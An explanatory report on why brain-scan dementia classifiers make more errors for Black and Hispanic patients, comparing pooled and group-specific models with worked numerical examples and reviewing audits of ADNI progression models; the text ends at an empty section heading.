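# Racial Gaps in the Accuracy of Brain-Imaging Classifiers, and Why Pooled Models Can Serve Minority Patients Worse

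## Brain-scan classifiers, racial groups and measures of error

A brain-imaging classifier is a computer program that uses a scan of a person's brain to assign a diagnostic label, such as "cognitively normal" or "dementia". Researchers train a learning algorithm on many scans from people whom doctors have already diagnosed, and the algorithm fits a rule that separates the sick from the healthy. Much of this work concerns Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus and nearby parts of the brain enough to show on a scan. Several research groups have found that their classifiers make more mistakes for Black and Hispanic Americans than for White Americans. They disagree about the cause and the fix, and in particular about whether one model trained on everybody serves a minority group better than a model trained on that group alone.

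### From scan to label

Structural MRI is a scan of brain anatomy. In *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical method to classify people from these scans. They turned every image to the same orientation, evened out the brightness and removed the skull. Software then divided each brain into 144 regions and measured the volume of each one. Ho and colleagues trained the classifier on these volumes and each person's diagnosis, without the images themselves. They used XGBoost, an algorithm that builds a long series of small decision trees and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The model gives each person a score, and a cut-off turns the score into "normal" or "dementia".

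Functional MRI tracks brain activity over several minutes. Researchers usually summarise it as functional connectivity, meaning how strongly the activity of two regions rises and falls together. With 132 regions there are 8,646 pairs, which fill a square matrix. *Modeling Causal Interactions Across Brain Functional Subnetworks for Population-specific Disease Analysis* (2025) started from 132 regions with 150 time points each, but estimated directed links (how far activity in one region drives activity in another) rather than correlations. It averaged these into links between 11 large brain systems, which left 110 numbers per person, and trained a small neural network to classify people as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or Alzheimer's disease. MCI is measurable cognitive decline short of dementia, and it sometimes progresses to Alzheimer's disease.

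Classifiers learn to reproduce doctors' diagnoses, some of which are wrong. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running American study that supplies scans for much of this research, began in 2004 with diagnoses based on symptoms and memory tests. Aisen, Donohue and colleagues (2024) report in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* that later scans for amyloid, the protein deposit that marks Alzheimer's disease, found no build-up in about 25% of participants with mild dementia and 45% of those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools records from research centers across the United States, also relies mainly on clinical judgement. For *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, researchers labeled each NACC scan with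 the consensus diagnosis from the nearest clinic visit within six months. If doctors err more often for one racial group, a classifier trains on those errors, and the usual test then scores it against labels with the same kind of errors.

A classifier can also memorise the people in its training data, so its score on them means very little. Researchers therefore test it on other people, usually by cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the participants into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* used this method with 854 patients and 854 healthy controls of similar age and sex from the same sites. Each round used three parts for training, a fourth to choose the best version of the model, and the fifth for the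 score. Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, used nested cross-validation, which repeats the splitting within the training data to avoid tuning the model on the test participants. Neither method shows whether the whole dataset is unrepresentative, because training and test participants come from the same clinics and scanners. Ho and colleagues therefore also tested their models on separate cohorts.

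A pooled (or shared) model is trained on participants from all groups together, and a group-specific model is trained only on participants from a single racial or ethnic group. Ho and colleagues built a pooled model, trained separate models on White, Black and Hispanic participants, and tested all four on every group. The subgroup gap is the difference between two groups in a model's accuracy or error rate. To learn whether a pooled or group-specific model serves Black patients better, researchers have to score both on the same held-out Black participants rather than rely on the pooled model's average over everyone.

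### Counting the errors

Suppose a pooled model examines 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. These counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Model calls them diseased (correct) | 270 | 12 | 282 |
| Model calls them healthy (missed) | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Healthy people | 600 | 80 | 680 |
| Model calls them healthy (correct) | 540 | 78 | 618 |
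| Model calls them diseased (false alarm) | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97.5% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 79% | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of all people whom the model labels correctly, is 90% in both groups, but the model misses one in ten of group A's patients and four in ten of group B's. This difference doesn't show up in accuracy because group B contains few patients and the model does very well on its many healthy members. A program that called everybody healthy would be 80% accurate in group B.

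Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model detects. The share it misses is the false negative rate, which equals one minus sensitivity and is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model calls healthy. The false positive rate equals one minus specificity and is 10% in group A and 2.5% in group B.

A patient whose diagnosis is missed may lose the chance of early treatment with lecanemab or donanemab, drugs that slow decline in early Alzheimer's disease. A healthy person who is wrongly diagnosed faces fear and further tests, and perhaps treatment with drugs that Practical Neurology's *Understanding Disparities Associated with Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* describes as expensive and modest in effect.

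Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so patients and healthy people count equally however many there are of each. In *Structural brain imaging in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*, an algorithm given all the regional volumes separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 86% sensitivity and 92% specificity, a balanced accuracy of 89%. Balanced accuracy was only 68% for separating people whose mild cognitive impairment (MCI) would progress from people whose MCI would stay stable. The same balanced accuracy can also reflect very different errors. A model with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity gets 80%, and so does a model with the two figures swapped, although the first wrongly flags 35% of healthy people and the second misses 35% of patients. Researchers who care about subgroup gaps therefore need the two error rates as well.

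The remaining common measure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient above a random healthy person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; the cross-validated model with 854 patients reached 0.908. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing algorithms, but groups with equal AUCs can still receive very unequal care. If everyone in group B, sick or healthy, scores 0.2 lower than a similar person in group A, the order of scores within group B stays the same, so its AUC equals group A's. But with one cut-off for everybody, more of group B's patients fall below it and go undetected, while fewer of its healthy members get a false alarm.

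Small groups also make all these figures imprecise. Group B's 40% false negative rate comes from 8 misses in 20 patients, and the usual 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 22% to 61%.

### How the studies record race

American studies mostly ask participants to describe themselves using categories the federal government set out in 1997, which treat Hispanic or Latino as an ethnicity separate from race, so a person can be both Hispanic and Black. In the cohorts that Ho and colleagues used, participants or cohort staff recorded race and ethnicity separately. The team combined these records into three groups, non-Hispanic White, non-Hispanic African American and Hispanic White, and put the other 447 people, including every Asian and Native American participant, into "Other". The Health and Aging Brain Study–Health Disparities (HABS-HD), a Texas-based cohort, admits people who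 identify as non-Hispanic White, African American or Hispanic, according to *Sex differences in the association of cardiometabolic risk scores*. "Hispanic" may therefore have somewhat different meanings in different studies.

These categories are rough. Lim, Barnes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA* that the census counts people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White. They add that people's answers changed when the census reworded its question on Hispanic ethnicity, most notably between 2000 and 2010, which would not happen with a biological trait.

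Ho and colleagues therefore describe their groups as "socially defined" and say they do not use race as a stand-in for biology. They reason that self-reported race is associated with schooling, income, medical care and other illnesses, any of which can affect the brain, the test scores or the diagnosis. Practical Neurology reports little evidence that the inherent biology of Alzheimer's disease differs by race or ethnicity, though the amount of amyloid may differ. It also reports that, compared with White patients, diagnosis is delayed by about 3 months for Black patients and about 12 months for Hispanic patients.

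Researchers do not always interpret racial groups as social categories. Ho and colleagues later argue that the differences between their models support a role for "population-specific biological variation". Their design can't establish that, because they compared groups of similar age and sex but not of similar schooling or vascular health. In their main sample, Hispanic people with dementia averaged 11.8 years of education, compared with 15.7 for White people with dementia.

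### Who is in the datasets

| Dataset | People | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, all phases to 2024 (Aisen and colleagues) | 2,482 | 87.9% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| NACC with its imaging collection SCAN (Ho and colleagues) | 6,676 | 74.6% | 14.8% | 6.8% |
| iSTAGING, Alzheimer's sample (Wang and colleagues) | 2,095 | 73.4% | 10.7% | not listed |
| HABS-HD | 3,840 | 35.1% | 27.8% | 37.1% |

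In the ADNI row, Hispanic people also appear under a race. The NACC and HABS-HD rows count Hispanic people separately.

The Black share of ADNI participants rose from 4.8% in its first phase to 15.2% in the phase that began in 2016. Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues (2024), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core*, report that by April 2024 about 60% of new participants in the fourth phase came from under-represented groups, a category that also includes people with twelve years of schooling or less. They add that the health criteria of earlier phases excluded a disproportionate number of minority volunteers, partly because these volunteers had more coexisting illnesses. The Black participants in the older ADNI data are therefore probably healthier, apart from their memory, than Black patients in an ordinary clinic.

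The NACC sample is skewed differently. *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3* warns that it consists of volunteers and referred patients who are disproportionately White and highly educated. Chan, Xia and Kukull (2025), in *NACC data*, found that its racial make-up has shifted over the years and differs substantially between centers. Centers also differ in their scanners and diagnostic habits, so a difference between racial groups in a classifier's results may partly reflect differences between hospitals.

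Race and data source are also hard to separate in iSTAGING, a consortium that combines existing imaging studies. About 85% of the Black participants in its Alzheimer's sample come from just two sources, the University of Pennsylvania and the OASIS collection. The sample includes only about 28 Asian participants. About 41% of the whole sample comes from ADNI, so a finding from iSTAGING does not independently confirm one from ADNI.

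HABS-HD is the exception. It grew out of a study of older Latino people, and its organisers recruited with health disparities in mind. The sample used for *Modeling Causal Interactions* has 1,066 African American, 1,425 Hispanic and 1,349 non-Hispanic White participants. Their mean age is about 65, compared with 73 in ADNI.

The number of patients matters more for training a classifier than the number of participants, and the minority groups are even smaller when only patients are counted. The NACC and SCAN sample of Ho and colleagues contains 1,490 White, 147 Black and 142 Hispanic people with dementia. Their other two cohorts, ADNI and one from South Texas, add 747 White and 46 Black patients. In the NACC and SCAN sample, 15% of Black participants have dementia, compared with 30% of White participants, a difference like the one for group B in the invented table. The Black patients in that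 sample also seem to be further along in the disease. Among patients with a recorded score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test, Black patients averaged 18.2 points and White patients 21.0.

To measure representation across the field, Lim and colleagues searched PubMed for American brain-imaging studies related to Alzheimer's disease, read 11,871 articles in full and kept 2,464. In the 719 that reported the race or ethnicity of their own participants, the median sample was 88.9% White, 7.3% Black and 3.4% Hispanic, and the median share of Asian Americans was zero. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 76% are non-Hispanic White, 9% Black, 9% Hispanic and 5% Asian. Alzheimer's disease is more common among older Black Americans (13.8%) and older Hispanic Americans (12.2%) than among older non-Hispanic White Americans (10.3%), so the samples underrepresent Black and Hispanic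 patients more than the population shares suggest. A model trained on such samples learns mostly from White patients, which can raise its error rate for everyone else.

The remaining 1,745 articles reused data from 44 larger databases, and about 70% of these articles used ADNI. These medians are taken across papers, so the same few thousand volunteers are counted repeatedly.

Progress in representation has been slow. Lim and colleagues' abstract gives the median Black share as 3.39% in 1994–2017 and 8.29% in 2018–2022. The first figure looks like a slip, since their own table gives 3.39% as the Hispanic share for that period and 5.56% as the Black share. The real gain would therefore be smaller, and the Hispanic share did not change. Drug research has a similar record. In *Racial and Ethnic Reporting and Representation in US Alzheimer Clinical Trials*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed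 71 trials with results published between 1997 and 2023 and found little improvement in either reporting or representation. The imaging figures also cover only articles that reported race or named a database where readers could look it up. Another 1,160 articles met Lim and colleagues' criteria but did neither.

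## Why one shared model can make more errors for a smaller group

Most brain-imaging classifiers learn from samples that are between about 75% and 90% White. This imbalance matters mainly when the best rule for reading a scan differs between groups, because a pooled model then has to compromise, and the compromise favors the group that supplied most of the data. A separate model for the smaller group avoids the compromise but has far fewer people to learn from. Either the compromise or the smaller sample can cause more errors, and a simple calculation is enough to estimate roughly which will.

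### How the majority decides the fit

Training a model means choosing the rule with the smallest average error, or loss, over the training data. If group A makes up 90% of the participants and group B 10%, then

pooled loss = 0.9 × (average loss in group A) + 0.1 × (average loss in group B)

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, write the pooled loss as the sum of each group's average loss weighted by its share of the data. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, and a change to the classifier lowers group A's average loss by 1 point but raises group B's by 8. The pooled loss falls by 0.1, so the algorithm makes the change, even without any information about race.

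Dwork and colleagues construct an extreme case. Put in medical terms, one measurement separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, but a high value means disease in the majority and health in the minority. A linear classifier adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a cut-off. The most accurate one here gets everyone in the majority right and everyone in the minority wrong. Adding group membership as an input effectively gives each group its own cut-off, but the measurement still has the same weight in both groups, so no linear classifier can get more than half of the patients right in both groups.

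Real differences are surely milder, and they may not show up in overall accuracy. Dwork and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise suits, using photos of 462 men and 44 women wearing them. The pooled classifier's top ten women included one in a tuxedo, which is closer to what the men wore, while a classifier trained on the women's suits ranked other women higher. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate. Dwork and colleagues stress that this is only an anecdote, and the two lists shared eight of their ten women.

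### A worked example with a 90/10 mix

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model predicts how impaired a person is by multiplying each of 100 brain measurements by a weight and adding up the results. The measurements are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. A person's true impairment is also a weighted sum of these measurements, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The true weights are a list *a* in group A and a slightly different list *b* in group B. The squared distance between the lists (the sum of the squared differences) is 0.25, as it would be if 25 of the 100 weights differed by 0.1 each and the rest were identical.

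A model with weights *w* has an average squared error in group A of 1, from the noise, plus ‖*w* − *a*‖², the squared distance between its weights and the true ones. This second part is the excess error, the part that a better model could remove. The pooled loss is therefore

0.9 × ‖*w* − *a*‖² + 0.1 × ‖*w* − *b*‖² + 1

and it is smallest at *w* = 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*. The pooled weights lie one tenth of the way from the majority's true weights to the minority's. Excess error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.0025 in group A and 0.9² × 0.25 = 0.2025 in group B, which is 81 times as much.

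The average excess error across everyone is only 0.0225, which is easy to overlook next to noise of 1. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) prove in *To Split or Not to Split* that, with unlimited data, separate models cannot reduce the average error by more than the minority's share multiplied by the average disagreement between the two groups' true rules. A small group can therefore gain a lot from its own model while overall accuracy hardly changes. Recruiting more people in the same 90/10 mix doesn't help, because the best pooled weights stay the same.

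### How many minority participants a separate model needs

With a finite sample, every model also has an estimation error, because its weights partly reflect the particular people who happened to take part. Fitting one weight from *n* people leaves a random error with a variance of about 1/*n*, so 100 weights add about 100/*n* to the excess error. If group B has *n* participants, a group-specific model learns from those *n* people and the pooled model learns from 10*n*. Group B's excess error is then about

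- 100/*n* with the group-specific model
- 0.2025 + 10/*n* with the pooled model

The two models serve group B equally well at *n* = 90/0.2025, or about 444 minority participants in a total sample of about 4,440. With fewer minority participants, the pooled model serves group B better, even though its weights are wrong for that group, and with more, the group-specific model serves it better.

As a compromise between one shared model and fully separate ones, Dwork and colleagues train one model per group but include the other group's data at a reduced weight, which they choose by cross-validation. In the invented example, with 444 minority participants, the best weight for each majority participant is about one eleventh.

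| Minority participants | Excess error in group B, pooled model | Group-specific model | Group-specific model with down-weighted majority data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.253 | 0.500 | 0.190 |
| 444 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 | 0.213 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.205 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

The last column assumes that the researcher knows how far apart the two groups' true weights are, so the mixed approach may do less well in practice than it does here, where it looks best everywhere. Researchers must estimate the right mixing weight from the same small minority sample. At 444 participants, a pooled model that counts both groups equally gives group B almost the same excess error as the mixed approach (0.125), but raises group A's from 0.025 to 0.125. Giving each group its own weighted model avoids this increase.

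The example rests on several approximations. The 100/*n* formula understates the error when *n* is not much larger than the number of measurements. For normally distributed measurements, the exact formula has *n* − 101 in the denominator, which moves the break-even point from 444 to about 550. Real regional volumes are correlated, since people with large heads tend to have larger volumes in every region, so 144 volumes contain less than 144 independent pieces of information. Most algorithms also penalise large weights, which reduces estimation error and probably lowers the number of people that a separate model needs. Finally, the example predicts a score, whereas a classifier makes a mistake only when someone's score falls on the wrong side of the cut-off.

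Within those limits the break-even point has a simple formula:

(number of measurements × noise variance) ÷ (majority share × squared distance)

| Change to the example | Break-even number of minority participants |
|---|---|
| None | 444 |
| Squared distance 0.05 | 2,222 |
| Squared distance 0.5 | 222 |
| 20 measurements | 89 |
| 500 measurements | 2,222 |
| Noise variance 2 | 889 |
| Minority share 1% | 404 |
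| Minority share 30% | 571 |
| Minority share 50% | 800 |

The number of minority participants, the number of measurements and the difference between the groups matter more than the minority's share of the sample. With the 144 volumes that Ho and colleagues used, and the same invented distance and noise, the break-even point is between 600 and 700 people. Their main sample had roughly 990 Black and 450 Hispanic participants, but only about 145 in each group had dementia. The true distance could easily be several times larger or smaller than 0.25, so either kind of model could be more accurate with datasets of this size.

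### What the theorems add

Dwork and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite list of candidate classifiers. They define Δ as the largest possible difference between two groups in how much their error changes when one candidate replaces another. Once a group's own sample reaches (2/Δ²) × log(2 × number of candidates/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, their guarantee for that group is best when the other group's data are left out entirely. With 1,000 candidates, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,100 people. Doubling Δ to 0.2 reduces it to about 530. These are worst-case figures, and smaller samples are often enough.

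Wang, Hsu and colleagues assume unlimited data and no restriction on the type of model. Under those assumptions, the error in the worse-off group is never higher with separate models than with a single model that ignores group. The size of the improvement depends on how much the true relationship between scan and diagnosis differs between the groups, and on how similar the groups' scans are regardless of diagnosis. If both groups have the same range of scans, and the true probability of disease for a given scan differs between them by 20 percentage points on average, separate models reduce the worse-off group's average error in predicting that probability by 10 points.

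Separate models help most when the two groups' scans look alike, because when the scans differ, a sufficiently flexible pooled model can use the differences to apply the right rule to each group. Suppose disease means a value above −5 in one group and below +5 in the other, and nearly everyone's value is close to their own group's threshold. A single threshold fails badly for one of the groups, but the rule "diseased if between −5 and +5" works for nearly everybody. Boosted decision trees can learn such a rule but a linear model can't, so a comparison of pooled and group-specific models may give different results for different algorithms.

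Wang, Hsu and colleagues checked this on 40 public datasets with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and with small decision trees. Separate models helped little where the groups' best classifiers were similar. They helped a lot in the two datasets where the groups had similar inputs but different best classifiers. But the groups were defined by an arbitrary yes/no variable in each dataset, and each had at least 8,000 people. No minority group in the brain-imaging samples described so far is nearly that large.

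A theorem for small samples estimates the benefit of separate models, but the uncertainty in that estimate grows as the smaller group shrinks. For a linear classifier with 100 measurements per person, the uncertainty stays above 1, the largest error possible, until the smaller group has about 40,000 people. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but doesn't help anyone choose a model for 150 patients.

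### Evidence from patient data

Researchers have seen both sides of the trade-off in real data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) mentions that separate classifiers made more errors for every group in preliminary tests, which it attributes to the smaller samples. Wang, Erus and colleagues found that a neural network trained on one group usually did better on that group than a network trained on a different group. For example, a network trained on women's data had an AUC of 0.942 for detecting Alzheimer's disease in women, compared with 0.928 for one trained on men's data. One of the exceptions was the Asian group in the Alzheimer's sample, which had only about 28 people. The trade-off would lead us to expect an exception for such a small group, although this comparison didn't include a pooled model.

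Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, ran a fuller comparison on six clinical datasets, with groups defined mostly by age and sex. On five of the six, training a separate logistic regression for each group gave a lower overall test error than training one model without group information. On four datasets, however, at least one group did worse with its own model than with the shared one, by about 8 percentage points or more. In a dataset that grouped patients by age and HIV status, one group did 23 points worse. Separate models can therefore lower overall error and still harm groups they are meant to help, and only testing each group will reveal that harm.

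The same team also tested a simpler option, giving the pooled model each person's group as an extra input. In a screening model for sleep apnea, adding age group and sex lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. But it raised the error for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7% and for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9%. The team reports the same pattern on test data. The model added one adjustment for age and one for sex, and the sum of the two is wrong for some combinations of age and sex.

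Their kidney example does involve race. They predicted death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by sex and race (White, Black or other). Adding sex and race as inputs raised the error for Black men by 2.7 points. Training a model only on Black women's data cut that group's error by more than 30 points, from 55.5%. That improvement is implausibly large. The test set had only about 410 patients across six groups, so the estimate for Black women probably rests on a few dozen people at most.

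In *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, Schnack and Kahn (2016) calculate how accurate brain-scan classifiers would be if two equally large groups of patients shared only half of the brain changes that identify the disease. A model that is 90% accurate in the group it was trained on would be about 74% accurate in the other. A model trained on both groups would be about 87% accurate in each. Schnack and Kahn were considering clinical differences among people with schizophrenia, such as how long they had been ill, but the calculation applies to any grouping. Pooling reduces accuracy fairly little here because the groups are equal in size. With a 90/10 mix, accuracy in the smaller group would be closer to 74%.

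### One cut-off for two groups

A pooled model can also miss more patients in one group even when the disease has the same effect on everyone's brain. In an invented example, a model uses a single measurement, such as hippocampal volume in standard units. In group A, healthy people average 0 and patients average −1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model classifies anyone below −0.75, the halfway point, as diseased.

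Schnack and Kahn calculate the share of people classified correctly in this situation as Φ(*d*/2), where *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. Here *d* is 1.5, so sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(0.75), or 77%.

Now suppose that everyone in group B, sick or healthy, measures 0.3 higher. Healthy people average 0.3 and patients average −1.2.

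| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77% | 67% |
| Specificity | 77% | 85% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 33% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 76% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The model misses a third of group B's patients and less than a quarter of group A's. The AUC is the same for both groups, and balanced accuracy is only one point lower for group B, so a study that reported only those two measures would not show this gap. A shift in the other direction would swap group B's two error rates, giving it more false alarms and fewer missed patients.

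The 0.3 shift could come from anything that changes the measurement without changing the disease, such as a different scanner, a different average age or head size, or better general health among the volunteers from one group. More data doesn't remove it, and balancing the groups narrows the gap in sensitivity only slightly. With equal numbers from each group, the best shared cut-off moves to −0.6, sensitivity rises to 82% in group A and 73% in group B, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.

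A separate cut-off for group B, at −0.45, restores 77% for both measures. This needs far fewer people than a separate model. The average of 100 healthy people has a standard error of 0.1, which is enough to detect a shift of 0.3, but 100 people are too few to fit 100 weights. In a linear model, adding group membership as an input has the same effect, because it gives each group its own starting point.

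### Where a gap can come from

Chen and colleagues split each group's error into three parts. Variance is the error due to a limited training sample. Bias is the error that remains with unlimited data because the type of model can't fit the group well. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available measurements. The subgroup gap is the sum of the differences in the three parts. In the 90/10 example, group B's error under the pooled model is 10/*n* from variance, 0.2025 from bias and 1 from noise, and the noise is the same in both groups.

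Splitting the gap into parts is useful because the parts have different remedies. To estimate how much of a gap comes from variance, Chen and colleagues train the model on increasingly large samples and extrapolate the trend. When they predicted from census data whether people earned over $50,000, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggest that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

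They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates although they died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%. So the smallest group isn't always the worst served, and you can't predict the direction of a gap from the number of participants in each group.

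Differences in how common the disease is can also create a gap. In the main sample of Ho and colleagues, 15% of Black participants and 30% of White participants had dementia. Suppose the cut-off example applied to both groups with no shift. An algorithm that maximises accuracy puts the cut-off lower when patients are rare, because calling someone healthy is then usually right. The best cut-off would be about −1.3 for a group with 30% patients and −1.9 for a group with 15%. Sensitivity would then be 57% in the first group and 34% in the second, although the scans and the disease are the same. Both separate models and a pooled model that could distinguish the groups would produce this gap.

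The difference in disease rates between the groups in this sample reflects who volunteered. In the population as a whole it runs the other way, so a model trained on this sample would learn the wrong starting assumption about how common the disease is in each group. Weighting patients and healthy people equally within each group fixes this, as does setting the cut-off afterwards. A single shared cut-off gives both groups the same error rates, but a positive result then means something different in each group. At a cut-off of −0.75, 59% of the people flagged in the first group would really have the disease, compared with 38% in the second. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no score can both mean the same thing in two groups and have equal error rates, unless its predictions are perfect or the disease is equally common in both.

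Noisier measurements can be told apart from a simple shift because they lower the AUC as well as accuracy. If worse scanners added 0.5 to the variance of group B's measurements, the group's sensitivity and specificity would both fall from 77% to 73%, even with the best cut-off. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors unless it gets more information or does worse than it could for at least one group. The remedy is a better scan, or an additional test that provides information the scan doesn't.

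Wrong diagnoses are harder to detect because they affect the test data as well as the training data. Schnack and Kahn estimate measured accuracy as κ × true accuracy + (1 − κ)/2, where κ measures how reliable the diagnoses are and equals 1 when they are perfect. A model that is truly right 90% of the time would score 86% in a group with a κ of 0.9 and 78% in a group with a κ of 0.7, an 8-point gap caused entirely by errors in the diagnoses. The formula assumes that these errors are random, which doesn't hold if doctors systematically diagnose one group later.

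| Source of the gap | More minority participants | Balancing the groups | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Cures it | Doesn't help, and can add error | Makes it worse |
| Different link between scan and diagnosis | Helps a pooled model only partly | Moves error from the minority to the majority | Cures it, given enough people |
| Shifted baseline | No effect with a shared cut-off | Hardly changes the gap | Cures it, but a separate cut-off is cheaper |
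| Different share of patients in the sample | Only if it evens out the shares | Works if done by diagnosis within each group | Can create the gap |
| Noisier measurements | No | No | No |
| Less reliable diagnoses | No | No | No |

Balancing the groups can't make up for too few examples because it adds no people. If the groups are alike, the ordinary pooled model is already the best use of the data, and counting a small group's members several times makes the fit depend more on which members happened to be sampled.

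Several of these sources can occur together and cancel out. The Black patients in the sample of Ho and colleagues seem to have more advanced disease than the White patients, and advanced disease is easier to see on a scan. If group B's patients in the cut-off example are likewise moved 0.3 further from its healthy members, sensitivity in group B returns to 77%, the same as in group A, and specificity stays at 85%. The model then appears to work better for group B, but a group B patient is still more likely to go undetected than a group A patient at the same stage of disease.

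## Audits of trained models by racial group

An audit counts a trained model's errors separately for each group, without retraining it. Few research teams have audited Alzheimer's classifiers, and most had too few minority patients to measure a gap precisely. In the most detailed audit, models missed far more Hispanic patients than non-Hispanic ones. Two other studies found that classifiers developed mainly on White people still work in other populations. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things.

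### Predicting who will get worse

Yuan, Linn and Hubbard (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness of Machine Learning Models for Alzheimer Disease Progression*, examined models that predict whether a person will decline. They used data from 1,730 ADNI participants, 92% of them White, who attended at least two visits between 2005 and 2017. Each model received brain volumes from structural MRI, results from PET scans (which use a radioactive tracer to measure brain metabolism or protein deposits), protein levels in spinal fluid, and scores on memory and thinking tests. A gap in accuracy between racial groups therefore can't be attributed to the scans alone, because it could also come from the test scores, which depend partly on schooling.

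Yuan and colleagues compared logistic regression, a support vector machine (which fits the boundary with the widest margin between two classes), and a recurrent neural network (which processes a person's visits in order). They scored the models by ten-fold cross-validation, which gave ten test sets.

Yuan and colleagues applied three fairness criteria. A model meets *equal opportunity* if its sensitivity is the same in every group, and *equalized odds* if its false positive rate is also the same. It meets *demographic parity* if it predicts decline for the same share of each group, regardless of how many people in it actually decline. The invented model with 1,000 people near the start of this report fails all three, and it flags 37% of group A and 14% of group B. But a perfect model would also fail demographic parity there, because a third of group A and a fifth of group B have the disease.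 Yuan and colleagues note that when disease rates differ, demographic parity may be undesirable and no model can meet all three criteria.

The table shows how many percentage points lower sensitivity was for the minority group, with the standard deviation across the ten test sets in parentheses.

| Algorithm | Hispanic vs non-Hispanic, normal to MCI | Hispanic vs non-Hispanic, MCI to Alzheimer's | Black vs White, MCI to Alzheimer's |
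|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 23.1 (10.1) | 48.2 (17.3) | 14.5 (51.6) |
| Support vector machine | 27.8 (9.8) | 36.6 (13.9) | 12.3 (35.1) |
| Recurrent network | 20.9 (5.5) | 24.1 (5.4) | 28.4 (16.8) |

These are large gaps, but very few people produced them.

| Group | Progressed from normal to MCI | Progressed from MCI to Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| White | 42 | 298 |
| Black | 5 | 7 |
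| Asian | 2 | 6 |
| Hispanic (any race) | 5 | 10 |

Among participants who went on to develop Alzheimer's disease, an average test set contained one Hispanic person and fewer than one Black person. The 48-point gap amounts to roughly five people. If a model detected three of the seven Black participants who developed the disease, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 16% to 75%. Yuan and colleagues ran no significance tests, partly because the groups were small, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about these groups.

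The Hispanic gap appears with all three algorithms and at both stages of the disease, but all six figures come from the same 15 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The size of the gap also depended on the algorithm. For progression to Alzheimer's disease, the recurrent network had half the gap of logistic regression on the same data.

A badly placed cut-off probably doesn't explain the Hispanic gap. With a shifted baseline, the models would have missed more Hispanic participants who progressed but raised fewer false alarms. Instead, they made both errors more often for Hispanic than for non-Hispanic participants, and also predicted progression more often. This pattern suggests that the models ranked Hispanic participants less accurately, although only 20 of them had stable MCI and 13 stayed normal.

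In Yuan and colleagues' study, the models' errors for Black participants with MCI are better read as missed cases of Alzheimer's disease than as false predictions of it. The models predicted progression for this group 10.5 to 12.6 percentage points less often than it occurred, and sensitivity was lower than for White participants. Yuan and colleagues, however, write that the models tended to wrongly predict Alzheimer's disease in this group.

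The figures for Asian participants are also inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues report that, with logistic regression, sensitivity for progression to MCI was 25.6 points lower for Asian participants than for White participants. But they also report a sensitivity of 9.6% for Asian participants with that algorithm and no more than 27.7% for White participants with any algorithm, so the gap can't exceed about 18 points. Only two Asian participants were in that category, so neither the reported gap nor the 9.6% sensitivity is very informative.

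The models were poor at detecting early decline in any group. Among White participants who progressed from normal cognition to MCI, the three algorithms detected between 16% and 28%. Equal sensitivity across racial groups at that level would satisfy a fairness criterion, but the models would still miss most people who progress.

### A 99% score in one group

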